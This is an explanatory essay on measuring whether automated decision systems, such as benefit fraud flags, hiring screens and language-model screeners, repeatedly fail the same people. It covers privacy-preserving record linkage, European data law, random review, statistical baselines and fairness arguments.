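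Matching errors can also cause false flags. If the agency's software matches the claimant to another worker with the same name, it will attribute that worker's earnings to her and hold her payment, perhaps every month. An auditor who links the files with the same matching rule will find the same earnings and conclude that the flags were correct. The audit should therefore match people by different details from those the software used, and "wrong person" should be one of the permitted causes. Asking the claimant where she has worked may be the quickest check.

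### The privacy objection

To count how often software wrongly accused someone, an organisation has to keep false accusations that it could otherwise delete as soon as a clerk cleared them. Each one stays on file next to the names of the person's partner and children, and perhaps next to flags from other organisations. A fraud team that sees four entries may well decide that the person is a risk, and the record would then cause the harm it was meant to measure. Bommasani and colleagues listed privacy and the linking of individuals as the challenge in measuring whether systems fail the same people.

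Linking records to find mistakes would collect more about people than organisations already share through databases of accusations such as Cifas. A Cifas marker has to meet a standard of evidence, while the record described here would include every hold and document demand. The existing databases are therefore a weak answer to the objection that linking records would be a new kind of surveillance, but several better technical answers are available.

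A keyed pseudonym is a code that software computes from a person's identifier and a secret key. The same person always gets the same code, and nobody without the key can work out whose it is. The key is needed because identifiers are easy to guess. For example, US Social Security numbers have only nine digits, so without a key in the formula, an attacker could compute the codes for all billion possibilities and look up each person's code. According to Taylor Wessing's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), a law firm's summary of draft European guidance, an organisation may replace identifiers or delete them, depending on its purpose. To count decisions by person, it has to replace them, because deletion would break the link between decisions about the same person.

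The European Data Protection Board's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) describes a company that offers medical advice through an app and whose quality-control staff see only coded data. When they find that someone received wrong advice, they send the code and a message to a separate team, which can identify the user and pass the message on. A benefit agency's auditors could work the same way. However, pseudonyms make splitting worse, because "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" produce unrelated codes and the auditors can't see that the names are alike. A neighbour who knows the months in which the woman's benefit stopped might also recognise her entries without the key that links codes to names.

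Keeping records only briefly limits the damage from a leak or misuse, but it also hides decisions that recur months apart. The woman's flags came in February, May, July and October. If the agency deleted entries after three months, its file would never show more than two at once. A better compromise is to keep full entries for the counting period and the time needed to review them, then keep only totals that don't identify anyone.

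A third party could hold the counts, so no bank or agency sees the others' entries. In another EDPB example, a data centre links health data from hospitals with a labour agency's data on risks at work. Researchers see only coded data, and only a separate trust centre can link the codes. If a study finds a serious risk to someone, the trust centre reverses the code and the hospital contacts the person. The same structure could link false flags from banks and benefit agencies, but it would be an attractive target for hackers. It would also become another fraud database if members could look up an individual's count. The trust centre should give members only totals for large groups, and report individual results to the person concerned.

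Cryptography can remove the need to trust one central body. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Secret sharing similarly hides the numbers, by splitting each one between servers. Suppose a bank has flagged a man twice and a benefit agency has flagged him once, and only the last two digits of any sum are kept. The bank splits its 2 into 71 and 31, and the agency splits its 1 into 45 and 56. Server A adds 71 and 45 to get 16, and server B adds 31 and 56 to get 87. Adding 16 and 87 gives 3, the man's total number of flags, although neither server received either organisation's count.

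Because the bank knows that it contributed 2, a published total of 3 still reveals the agency's flag. Publishing only the number of people who reached 3 would mostly prevent this. The method also requires both organisations to identify the man in the same way. It hides the details an investigator would need to tell three separate mistakes from one mistake with two consequences.

Finally, each person could hold their own record, as a set of signed receipts for adverse decisions. There would be no database to steal, and the person could include decisions by any organisation. But nobody can keep a receipt for a decision they don't know about, such as a fraud marker. Someone who loses an online account may lose the receipts stored in it, and a landlord could demand to see a clean record before letting a flat. Personal records would help individuals with complaints, but they would be a poor basis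 for counting, because the people with the most trouble may be the least able to keep them.

A simpler protection is to link decisions for only a random sample of people, such as 5,000 of an agency's 100,000 claimants. In the concentrated example, about 75 of the 5,000 would have three or more false flags, which gives an estimate of roughly 1,170 to 1,820 people in the whole population. If flags fell independently at 1%, the sample would contain about one such person. A 5% sample is therefore enough to discover the problem without linking records for the other 95%, but it can't protect those 95% from their next false flag. If the agency wants the count to trigger a review for any claimant, it needs a counter for everyone, and the privacy objection then applies in full.

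### What European law allows

Coded records usually remain personal data for the organisation that can decode them. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines pseudonymisation as processing after which nobody can link the data to a person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect.

Three principles in Article 5 of the European Union's regulation matter most for the record. Purpose limitation bars an organisation from using data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Data minimisation restricts the data to what that purpose requires. Storage limitation lets the organisation keep them in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. Ireland's Data Protection Commission adds, in *Principles of Data Protection*, that organisations should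 process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. On that reading, an agency would struggle to justify a permanent file on every claimant if a sample could answer its question.

The principle of accuracy, also in Article 5, requires organisations to erase or correct inaccurate data, so an agency can correct a false flag instead of deleting it. For example, it can change "suspected of hiding earnings" to "wrongly suspected of hiding earnings in February", which is true. The agency can make this correction in the claims file and keep the corrected version in a separate error record.

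An agency that counts its own errors can probably satisfy the purpose rule. Under Article 6 of the European Union's regulation, organisations must consider, among other things, the link between the old and new purposes, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Reuse for statistics also counts as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. Recital 162 limits this to results that nobody uses for decisions about a particular person, so it covers measurement but not a counter that triggers an individual review. In the UK, according to the ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse*, reuse to ensure or demonstrate compliance with a data protection principle is also compatible, though the organisation still needs a lawful basis. Checking whether flags are accurate would arguably qualify.

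Linkage across organisations is harder. The GDPR allows it only if each organisation has its own lawful basis for sharing or receiving the data. A bank could argue that it has a legitimate interest, which it would have to weigh against the customer's interests and rights. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so they need a basis in law, which may specify who receives the data and how long they may keep it. Organisations could ask people for consent, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. The safest basis for linking banks' data with benefit agencies' data would be a statute that names the body doing the linking and limits what it may release.

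Replacing names with codes does not remove the duty to tell people who will receive their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned an EU banking authority that sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the firm Deloitte without telling them beforehand. The court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may be unable to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the sender can identify them, and it applies before the transfer. The case fell under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which is separate from the GDPR. If courts apply the same reasoning to the GDPR, an agency would have to tell claimants before it sent coded flags to a trust centre.

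The EDPB had written a few months earlier that coded data remain personal even when someone else holds the key, a claim that now looks too broad. Its newer draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, was open for comment until 30 October 2026. As Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'*, the draft accepts that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another.

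### Errors that nobody appeals

Even a perfectly linked record can miss most false flags if its "outcome on review" field depends on appeals. The woman with the housing benefit never appealed, so her total would be zero if only successful appeals were counted.

Few denials in American health insurance are appealed, so appeal records can leave many wrong denials uncounted. The American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private insurers that provide Medicare benefits and often require approval before treatment. These insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so about 9% of all denials were successfully appealed. The share of denials that were wrong could range from that 9%, if no unappealed denials were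 wrong, to about 98%, if all of them were. Even the 9% is uncertain as an error rate, because some appeals succeed when a doctor supplies a missing document. In the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Both sets of figures cover all denials, whether software or a person made them.

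The remedy is to review a random sample of flagged cases, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose an agency issues 12,000 flags in a year, and claimants appeal 600 and win 480. Investigators then review 400 flags chosen at random and find that 240 were false. An estimated 60% of all flags were therefore false, plus or minus about 5 percentage points. That is roughly 7,200 flags, of which only one in fifteen was overturned on appeal.

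The US unemployment programme applies this method to denials. O'Rourke reports that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over the past ten years. The programme also publishes an adjusted rate, which leaves out errors that an appeal or the agency had already corrected. The difference between the two rates indicates how many errors appeals and the agency catch.

A random sample of flags contains too many from the people who receive the most, so using it to count people requires a correction. In the five-person example, half of all flags are Anna's, although she is only one of four people with any. The US Department of Labor warns of the same effect in its samples of payments, where long-term claimants are more likely to appear and need a lower weight. For flags, the agency can weight each sampled flag by one divided by that person's number of flags. Or it can pick flagged people at random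 and review all their flags, which costs more per person but lets the investigator see whether one uncorrected mistake produced the rest. The investigator should judge each flag without knowing how many others the person has, to avoid treating a long list as evidence of guilt.

Random review can also miss errors. In the US Department of Labor's 2024 samples, investigators did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of denied cases, depending on the type of denial, compared with 19% of paid cases. They can use employers' records and the case file, but the claimant may be the only one who knows that an employer left out a month's wages or that a letter went to an old address.

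The review can also harm the people it selects. WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* warns that claimants who don't fully respond to a random audit may have their benefits interrupted. An agency that wants to measure harm should first check the records it can obtain without the claimant's help, and make any interview voluntary. If it demands documents, it should add the demand to the claimant's record as another adverse decision.

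## Measuring whether errors concentrate on the same people

With a record that links decisions to people, an organisation can count each person's false flags. Some people will have several by chance, so the counts mean little until the organisation compares them with what chance would produce. If chance would produce 20 claimants with three or more false flags in a year, finding 50 would be a warning sign that errors are concentrating on the same people.

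### Four measures

The simplest measure is the distribution of false flags per person, as in the earlier table for 100,000 people. It should include people with no false flags, because comparing the distribution with chance requires counting everyone the software checked.

A shorter summary is the share of all false flags that go to the 1% of people with the most. In the earlier example of 12,000 false flags among 100,000 people, those 1,000 people receive about 41% of the flags when errors are concentrated. This should be compared with about 14%, the share they would receive if everyone faced the same rate. Even that share is well above 1%, because there are far fewer flags than people and most people get none.

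The rate of systemic rejection is the share of people rejected by every decision-maker that assessed them. It suits situations where one acceptance is enough, such as looking for a job or a bank account. It is less useful for a benefit claimant who deals with a single agency, because she can lose her home if four payments are held in a year, even if the other eight arrive on time. It also treats someone with nine rejections and one acceptance the same as someone with ten acceptances.

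Finally, the agency can divide the number of people with a given outcome, such as three or more false flags, by the number expected under the independence baseline. A ratio of 1 means the outcome is as common as expected by chance, and a ratio of 2 means it is twice as common. The binomial formula gives the expected number when every decision has the same error rate, and the calculation takes a little more work when the rates differ.

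### The expected number of rejections

Suppose a man applies to three lenders, which reject 20%, 40% and 50% of their applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all three reject him is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4%. The chance that exactly two reject him is the sum of the chances of three cases, one for each lender that could accept him.

| Rejections | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
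| None | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 24% |
| One | (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5) | 46% |
| Two | (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5) | 26% |
| Three | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 4% |

Statisticians call this the Poisson-binomial distribution. If decision $j$ has rejection rate $r_j$, the chance of exactly $t$ rejections is

$$P(t)=\sum_{A:\,|A|=t}\;\prod_{j\in A} r_j\prod_{j\notin A}(1-r_j)$$

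where the sum runs over every set $A$ of $t$ decisions that could be the rejections. If all the rates are equal, the formula reduces to the binomial one.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to these three lenders, and 90 of them are rejected by all three. The expected number is 40, so the ratio is 2.25 and the excess is 50 people.

Using the average rejection rate instead of the separate rates can make the estimate too high or too low. The average here is 36.7%, and its cube is 4.9%, so the expected number would be 49 instead of 40. The estimate is too low if half the people apply to three lenders that each reject 10%, and the other half to three that each reject 60%. The expected rate of systemic rejection is then (0.1% + 21.6%) ÷ 2, or about 10.9%, but cubing the overall average of 35% gives only 4.3%. The analyst should therefore calculate each person's chances from the decisions that person faced,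 and then average over people.

An agency can also estimate the baseline by simulation, without a formula. It randomly reassigns January's false flags among the people the software checked that month, does the same for every other month, and counts how many people end up with three or more. After a thousand repetitions, the average count is the expected number, and the spread of the counts shows how much that number varies by chance.

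The ratio's maximum depends on the error rates. The most lenient of the three lenders rejects 20% of applicants, so systemic rejection cannot exceed 20%, and the ratio cannot exceed 5. If three decisions each have an error rate of 1%, chance alone would produce three errors for one person in a million, and the ratio could reach 10,000. A high ratio may therefore reflect low error rates as much as strong concentration.

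### Early tests of shared failure

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the ratio in 2022 to measure "outcome homogenization", their term for the same people receiving bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They expected the ratio to rise when decision-makers share training data or models. To test the effect of sharing data, they trained models for two or three different tasks, such as predicting a person's employment and health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on records from separate groups drawn from the same source. Using the same people's records usually raised the ratio but barely changed the error rates.

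The results for shared models were mixed. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, image classifiers built on one large general-purpose model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch. Whether two organisations share a component therefore doesn't reliably predict how often they will fail the same people, so assessors have to measure the outcomes.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems recognised emotions in faces, identified spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers compared three systems on each of 11 sets of test cases. In every set, all three systems failed on the same case more often than the baseline predicted. The ratio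 can be calculated for each set from the published error rates, and four of the results show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Test cases | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed | Ratio | Excess in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 2.9 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 | 10.2 |
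| Shopping reviews (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 | 3.8 |
| Spoken digits (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | About 200 | 0.2 |

The last row has by far the highest ratio but the smallest excess. Toups and colleagues found the same conflict in photographs of faces. The ratio was highest for faces whose expression human labellers agreed on, while the excess was highest for faces they disagreed about. Reporting only one of the two numbers can make the same system look alarming or harmless, so an organisation should report both.

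This audit, which followed the systems from 2020 to 2022, also produced the earlier finding that a system's gains in accuracy went mainly to cases its rivals already got right. Cases that both rivals got wrong made up 27% of an improving system's earlier errors, but only 10% of the errors it fixed. Amazon's system for judging the tone of texts, for example, became 2.5 percentage points more accurate on one set of reviews in a year. It fixed 78 cases that both rivals got wrong but began to fail on another 78 such cases, so the number that all three systems got wrong stayed the same. The audit covered photographs, recordings and reviews, so it is uncertain whether benefit or fraud software improves in the same way. An agency could check by counting how many of the people flagged repeatedly last year are still flagged by a new version.

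Two dermatologists who assessed 656 photographs of skin lesions also made errors on the same images, even more often relative to chance than two AI models did. For the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline predicted, and for the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' shared errors, however, did not differ significantly by skin tone.

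### Applying for ten jobs through one vendor

The hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues is the largest test on real decisions about people. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which assessed applicants by how they played 12 or 16 short online games measuring traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

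Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from any of them. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions rejected many more applicants than others. The researchers' baseline used the actual rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to, and at every number of applications, more people were rejected by all their positions than it predicted. They confirmed the result with a chi-squared test, which sums the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The total was 18,481, far more than chance could explain.

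In a few cases the cause was obvious. The vendor used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so a person who applied to two employers with the same model received the same score twice. But very few applicants did this, so most of the excess must have come from different models that scored the same play similarly.

Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and the vendor reused the results for any application in between. Someone who played badly because of a slow connection or a sleepless night would have had the same poor results used in every application for almost eleven months. Ten rejections could all stem from one inaccurate measurement, or they could be correct predictions by ten models using an accurate one. Researchers could learn more by checking whether people rejected everywhere did better after replaying the games.

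The study measures rejections, but it can't show how many were mistakes because the researchers had no independent evidence of how well applicants would have done the job. They also saw only the software's recommendations, not the employers' final decisions. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the paper contains no causal evidence.

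To test whether the independence baseline was realistic, the researchers applied it to an earlier experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters. The economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between October 2019 and April 2021 and recorded which ones led to a callback. The baseline fitted these results well. Of the invented applicants with two applications, 58.2% got no callback, against an expected 57.7%. Of the 124 with ten applications, four got no callback, against an expected eight. The chi-squared total was 20.05, and if the baseline were correct, a total at least that large would occur about 69% of the time.

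Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejections may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, for two reasons. The economists wrote their applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that can lead several employers to reject the same real person. Invented applicants also don't stop applying after finding a job. A real applicant who is hired after two applications never reaches ten, so those who do reach ten include more people whom employers keep rejecting.

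The researchers also ran a simulation that avoids the problem of people who stop early. Software that gives the same answer to the same input can be rerun, so they asked the vendor to score 1,000 random applicants with 495 of its models, and got results for 939 applicants. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person's options to models that had assessed people with overlapping applications. This left about 145 models per person on average, from which they picked some at random. Systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only when each person applied to 25 models, compared with 10 under the independence baseline.

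The exact figure of 25 is fragile, because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, and the result depends on a handful of applicants whom most models rejected. But the least successful applicant shows why the number is high. Ten models picked at random from all 495 would all reject that person about a third of the time, and 25 would do so about 6% of the time. Even a recommended applicant only enters the pool that a human recruiter considers.

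Being rejected by every screening model is also different from ending up without a job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) considers firms that take turns hiring the best remaining candidate. A candidate whom the first firm passes over may be at the top of the list when a later firm chooses. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether the firms share a ranking or each use their own, though sharing a ranking changes who those ten are. This is a good reason not to read the 4% as a rise in unemployment, but it doesn't apply to benefits or bank accounts. When an agency wrongly withholds one person's payment, for example, that doesn't free a place for anyone else.

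### Language models as decision-makers

Employers now also screen applicants with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that different models tend to make the same mistakes, and warned that employers could therefore systematically screen out the same applicants.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, asked whether such models behave like a single decision-maker or give widely varying answers. They tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions. The results fell in between. The models resembled one another, but people were rarely excluded with no alternative. Rewording the instructions also made a single model's predictions more varied. This suggests that two employers who use the same model may reach different decisions about some applicants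 without intending to.

A later experiment found much more exclusion. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models to choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a system that continues text into a useful assistant. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models rejected them. Both applicants came from the same pool, so a model should reject either one about half the time. If the models chose independently, only 1.1% of applicants would be systemically excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

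Much of the increase in systemic exclusion probably came from models getting better at the task, because post-training made them respond more to how well an applicant's skills and experience matched the job. If one of two candidates is clearly better, ten good judges will all reject the other. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and systemic exclusion after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Better selection and shared bias can therefore both raise systemic exclusion.

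The two experiments used different tasks and definitions, so they do not contradict each other. Results also depend on the options a model has. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined how often two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. When models could decline to choose, they agreed less often than they would by chance. When they had to choose, the strongest models agreed on more than 75% of their shared errors, against 50% by chance. A benefit agency could see the same effect if it let its software send doubtful cases to a clerk, so it should account for such a change when comparing ratios from before and after it.

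### When some people are harder to judge

The independence baseline assumes that a decision-maker is equally likely to reject anyone. But some applicants are weaker and some cases are harder, and these differences raise the number of repeated rejections even if no decision influences another.

The three lenders show how large the effect can be. Suppose a quarter of the 1,000 applicants have unstable incomes, and each lender rejects them at twice its average rate. The rates for this group are then 40%, 80% and 100%, so all three lenders would be expected to reject 32% of the group, or 80 people. To keep the lenders' overall averages the same, the rates for everyone else must fall to 13.3%, 26.7% and 33.3%, so all three would be expected to reject about nine of the others. This raises the expected number of people rejected by all three from 40 to 89. All three actually rejected 90 people, so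 the ratio of actual to expected falls from 2.25 to about 1.

Toups and colleagues tried the same adjustment on the commercial systems. To reproduce the results, they had to assume that about a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times as hard as average, an assumption they considered extreme. Difficulty probably explains part of the results, but the photographs that all the systems misread did not look especially hard to the researchers.

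Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a much larger effect in language models. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Across 72 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the models had seemed to agree far more than chance would predict, but this excess shrank sharply once the baseline included difficulty. Some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected.

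The only evidence of a question's difficulty was how many models got it wrong. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the excess agreement disappeared, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. It reappeared as they added models from other developers, some of which could answer those questions. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. An analyst must therefore decide beforehand which differences the baseline should allow for, then check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

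For rejections, it makes sense to adjust the baseline for real differences in merit if there is good evidence of them. A lender is right to turn down people who cannot repay, even if two other lenders also turn them down. For false flags, adjusting for how hard a case is can hide the problem. The woman with the housing benefit is a hard case only because the software mishandles payroll entries that arrive a month late. If the baseline allows for late entries, her four false flags count as expected, and the ratio shows no problem. The agency should start with the plain baseline and then add possible explanations one at a time. If adding late payroll entries lowers the ratio from 8 to 1, the agency needs to fix how the software handles them.

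### When some people face more decisions

People who face more decisions will have more false flags, even if every decision carries the same risk. Suppose an agency checks 90,000 people monthly and 10,000 people weekly, with a 1% false-flag rate per check. In a year, about 19 people in the first group and 154 in the second will have three or more false flags by chance alone. An analyst who assumes that everyone had the average of 16 checks would expect only 51 such people instead of 172, and would report a ratio of observed to expected cases of 3.4 when the correct ratio is 1.

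Using each person's own number of checks corrects the ratio. Even if the corrected ratio is 1, the 154 people may still have grounds for complaint, because they were falsely flagged and the agency chose to check them weekly. If it did so because of earlier false flags, the frequent checks are part of the harm done by the first error. The agency needs the corrected ratio to find the cause, and the uncorrected count of flags per person to know how much each person had to put up with.

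### When the numbers are small

Repeated errors are rare, so even a large dataset may contain few examples. In the hiring study, 84% of applicants applied only once, and 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. About 21 of those 522 people (4%) were rejected everywhere, with a margin of error from roughly 2.6% to 6%. That is enough to rule out chance, but not to tell whether systemic rejection was 100 or 300 times as common as chance would make it. The 10% figure for people who applied to four positions is much more precise, because it is based on 35,712 people.

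The ratio is least reliable when the expected number is close to zero. If an agency links the records of 5,000 people and expects one of them to have three or more false flags, it will by chance find at least three such people about one time in twelve. A ratio of 3 would be weak evidence in that case, but strong evidence if the agency observed 300 people and expected 100. The agency should always publish both counts along with the ratio.

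The agency can also check whether an apparent pattern is just bad luck. It finds the 1% of people with the most false flags from January to June, then calculates their share of the false flags from July to December. If only luck put them at the top, their share should fall to about 1%. In the concentrated version of the 100,000-person example, it would be about 29%. A share well above 1% shows that the same people are still getting the errors, but not whether the cause is a lasting trait or an old flag in their file.

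### When averages hide the worst cases

Average results for large groups can hide what happens to the people in them. American regulators usually look more closely if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The hiring vendor had published an analysis that pooled applications for many jobs, and every racial group met that threshold. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that Black applicants' selection rate fell below the threshold by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions, which received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. These shortfalls did not show up in the pooled data because better results in other positions offset them.

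Dividing people into smaller groups still does not reveal repeated harm to one person. In their 2022 experiments with census data, Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio of observed to expected failures for individuals and for racial groups. The ratio stayed close to 1 for groups but was higher for individuals. The models repeatedly failed some of the same people, but those people were spread across the groups, and a fairness audit by race, sex or age would have missed them.

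Even a measure designed to find repeated harm can be too coarse. Two agencies might each report 100 people with three or more false flags, even if nobody at the first has more than three and 20 people at the second have ten. An agency that publishes a single figure should also publish the full distribution, up to the highest count for any one person.

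## Weighing repeated harm to one person

Ten false flags may be worse when they all fall on one person than when they fall on ten people, for two reasons. Harm may grow faster than the number of errors, so that ten errors to one person do more damage in total. It may also be unfair for one person to bear all ten, even if the total damage is the same. An agency can test whether harm grows faster than errors by comparing the rent arrears of people with one, two or three held payments, but it cannot use such data to decide how much unfairness to accept.

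### When harm grows faster than the count

A harm function $h(n)$ gives the total harm a person suffers from $n$ adverse decisions. If every decision adds the same amount, the function is $h(n)=n$, and the total harm across people doesn't depend on who receives the errors. If each decision adds more harm than the last, a simple choice is $h(n)=n^2$. One error then causes a person 1 unit of harm, two cause 4 and ten cause 100, while ten errors spread across ten people cause 10 units in total.

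With $h(n)=n^2$, the 12,000 false flags among 100,000 people in the earlier example cause about 13,300 units of harm if everyone faces the same 1% false-flag rate, and about 36,000 if 2% of people face a 30% rate.

Real harm need not follow a square exactly. It often rises because people run out of reserves. Suppose the woman with the housing benefit has £350 in savings, adds £20 a month, and loses £150 in fees and interest each time the agency holds her payment. The holds in February, May and July leave her with £200, £110 and nothing, and in October she is £90 short. If the same four holds had come six months apart, she would never have had less than £110. The harm therefore depends on when the holds occur and how much she has saved, as well as on how many there are.

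Harm can also level off. Suppose a tenant's first missed rent payment costs £40 in fees, the second leads to an eviction that costs £4,000, and each later one costs another £40.

| How ten missed payments fall | Evictions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One each on ten people | 0 | £400 |
| Two each on five people | 5 | £20,200 |
| Five each on two people | 2 | £8,320 |
| All ten on one person | 1 | £4,360 |

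If two errors are enough to get a person evicted, ten errors to one person are much worse than one error to each of ten people, but two errors to each of five people are worse still, because all five could be evicted. An agency that looked only for people with very high error counts would miss most of these evictions. Other harms grow more slowly than the count. A fifth request for payslips, for example, may take little time if the claimant already has them in a folder. An agency should therefore estimate how harm grows with the count separately for each type of decision.

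### The precarity model

Nokhiz and colleagues simulated 10,000 households, with incomes based on American data for 2019, to study how setbacks build up for people whose lives are already unstable. They described each household by its income, net worth and health. For each of these, they recorded which tenth of the population the household belonged to, which gives 1,000 possible combinations.

The simulation runs for ten monthly rounds. In each round, software grants or refuses a benefit based on the household's current income, using a threshold that half the initial population meets. A good outcome can raise the household's income by 10%, and a bad one can lower it by 10%. The household then decides how to use its money. In one version of the model, it plans ahead to get the most from its spending. In the other, it picks among sensible short-term options, such as drawing on savings or selling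 possessions.

The researchers then calculated a precarity index for each variable from the sequence of states $\sigma$ that the household passed through:

$$p(\sigma)=0.2\,r(s_1)+0.8\,c(\sigma)\,\big(1+q(\sigma)\big)^{1.2}$$

Here $r(s_1)$ scores the starting state, $c$ measures how much the household moves between states, and $q$ is the share of downward moves minus the share of upward moves. As defined, $r$ gives better states a higher score, so a richer start would raise the index. The formula makes sense only if worse starting states score higher.

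In both versions, precarity rose clearly among the poorest 29% of households, rose less among the middle 52%, and stayed low or fell among the richest 19%. Losses of income also led to losses of net worth. The researchers then tried paying $1,500 a month to every household below the threshold and, separately, reducing the chance that a bad decision would push a household into a poorer state. Both measures reduced precarity if they began in the first round, but had a negligible effect if they began around the sixth.

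The results fit the idea that repeated losses compound, but they don't prove that an equal number of refusals harms poor households more. The software based its decisions on income, so poorer households probably received more refusals. The model also leaves out evictions and calculates health from income with a simple formula.

The index measures instability, which can differ from harm. Suppose one household is secure for four months and then insecure for four, while another alternates every month. Without the researchers' extra weights for some moves, the part of the index after the factor of 0.8 is about 0.87 for the first household and 1.17 for the second. Yet the second household has time to rebuild its savings between bad months and may well cope better. An agency could use the three variables to identify people at risk, but it would need real data on arrears or lost jobs for its harm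 function.

### Unfairness when the total is the same

Suppose each false flag costs the person flagged £20, however many they have already had. Ten flags cost £200 in total whether they fall on one person or ten, so any objection to giving them all to one person has to rest on fairness.

The best-known argument comes from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, among the leading critics discussed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They concede that one employer's arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody, unless it involves something wrong for other reasons, such as discrimination or a broken promise. An employer who ignores good applicants harms its own business, but it has no general duty to applicants to choose efficiently. The moral problem arises when many employers use the same software, or different software trained on the same data, because one quirk can then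 shut a person out of a whole sector. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even an accurate rule may not be justified if the person loses too much. Creel and Hellman therefore want to break up the uniformity and make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) similarly gives urgent priority to easing severe bottlenecks in algorithmic decision-making.

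The argument needs some changes before it applies to benefits. A claimant who meets the conditions is entitled to the money, so even one wrongful refusal wrongs her. The argument also relies partly on harm growing faster than the number of rejections, because being unable to get any job is far worse than ten times the disappointment of one rejection.

Creel's later, contractualist version focuses more on fairness. Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, judges a system by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject it, comparing individuals' complaints instead of adding them up. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel argues that people whom a shared algorithm excludes everywhere could reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than merely move it to other people.

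If ten flags that each cost £20 all fall on one person, she can complain of a £200 loss. If they were spread across ten people, nobody could complain of more than £20, so she has a good case for spreading them. A defender of the system could reply only if the risks were equal, which is rarely true of software. Someone whose employer enters pay late, or who shares a name with a debtor, faces a higher risk from the start. The defender therefore can rarely say that all ten people began with the same one-in-ten chance of receiving every flag, and so the same expected loss of £20.

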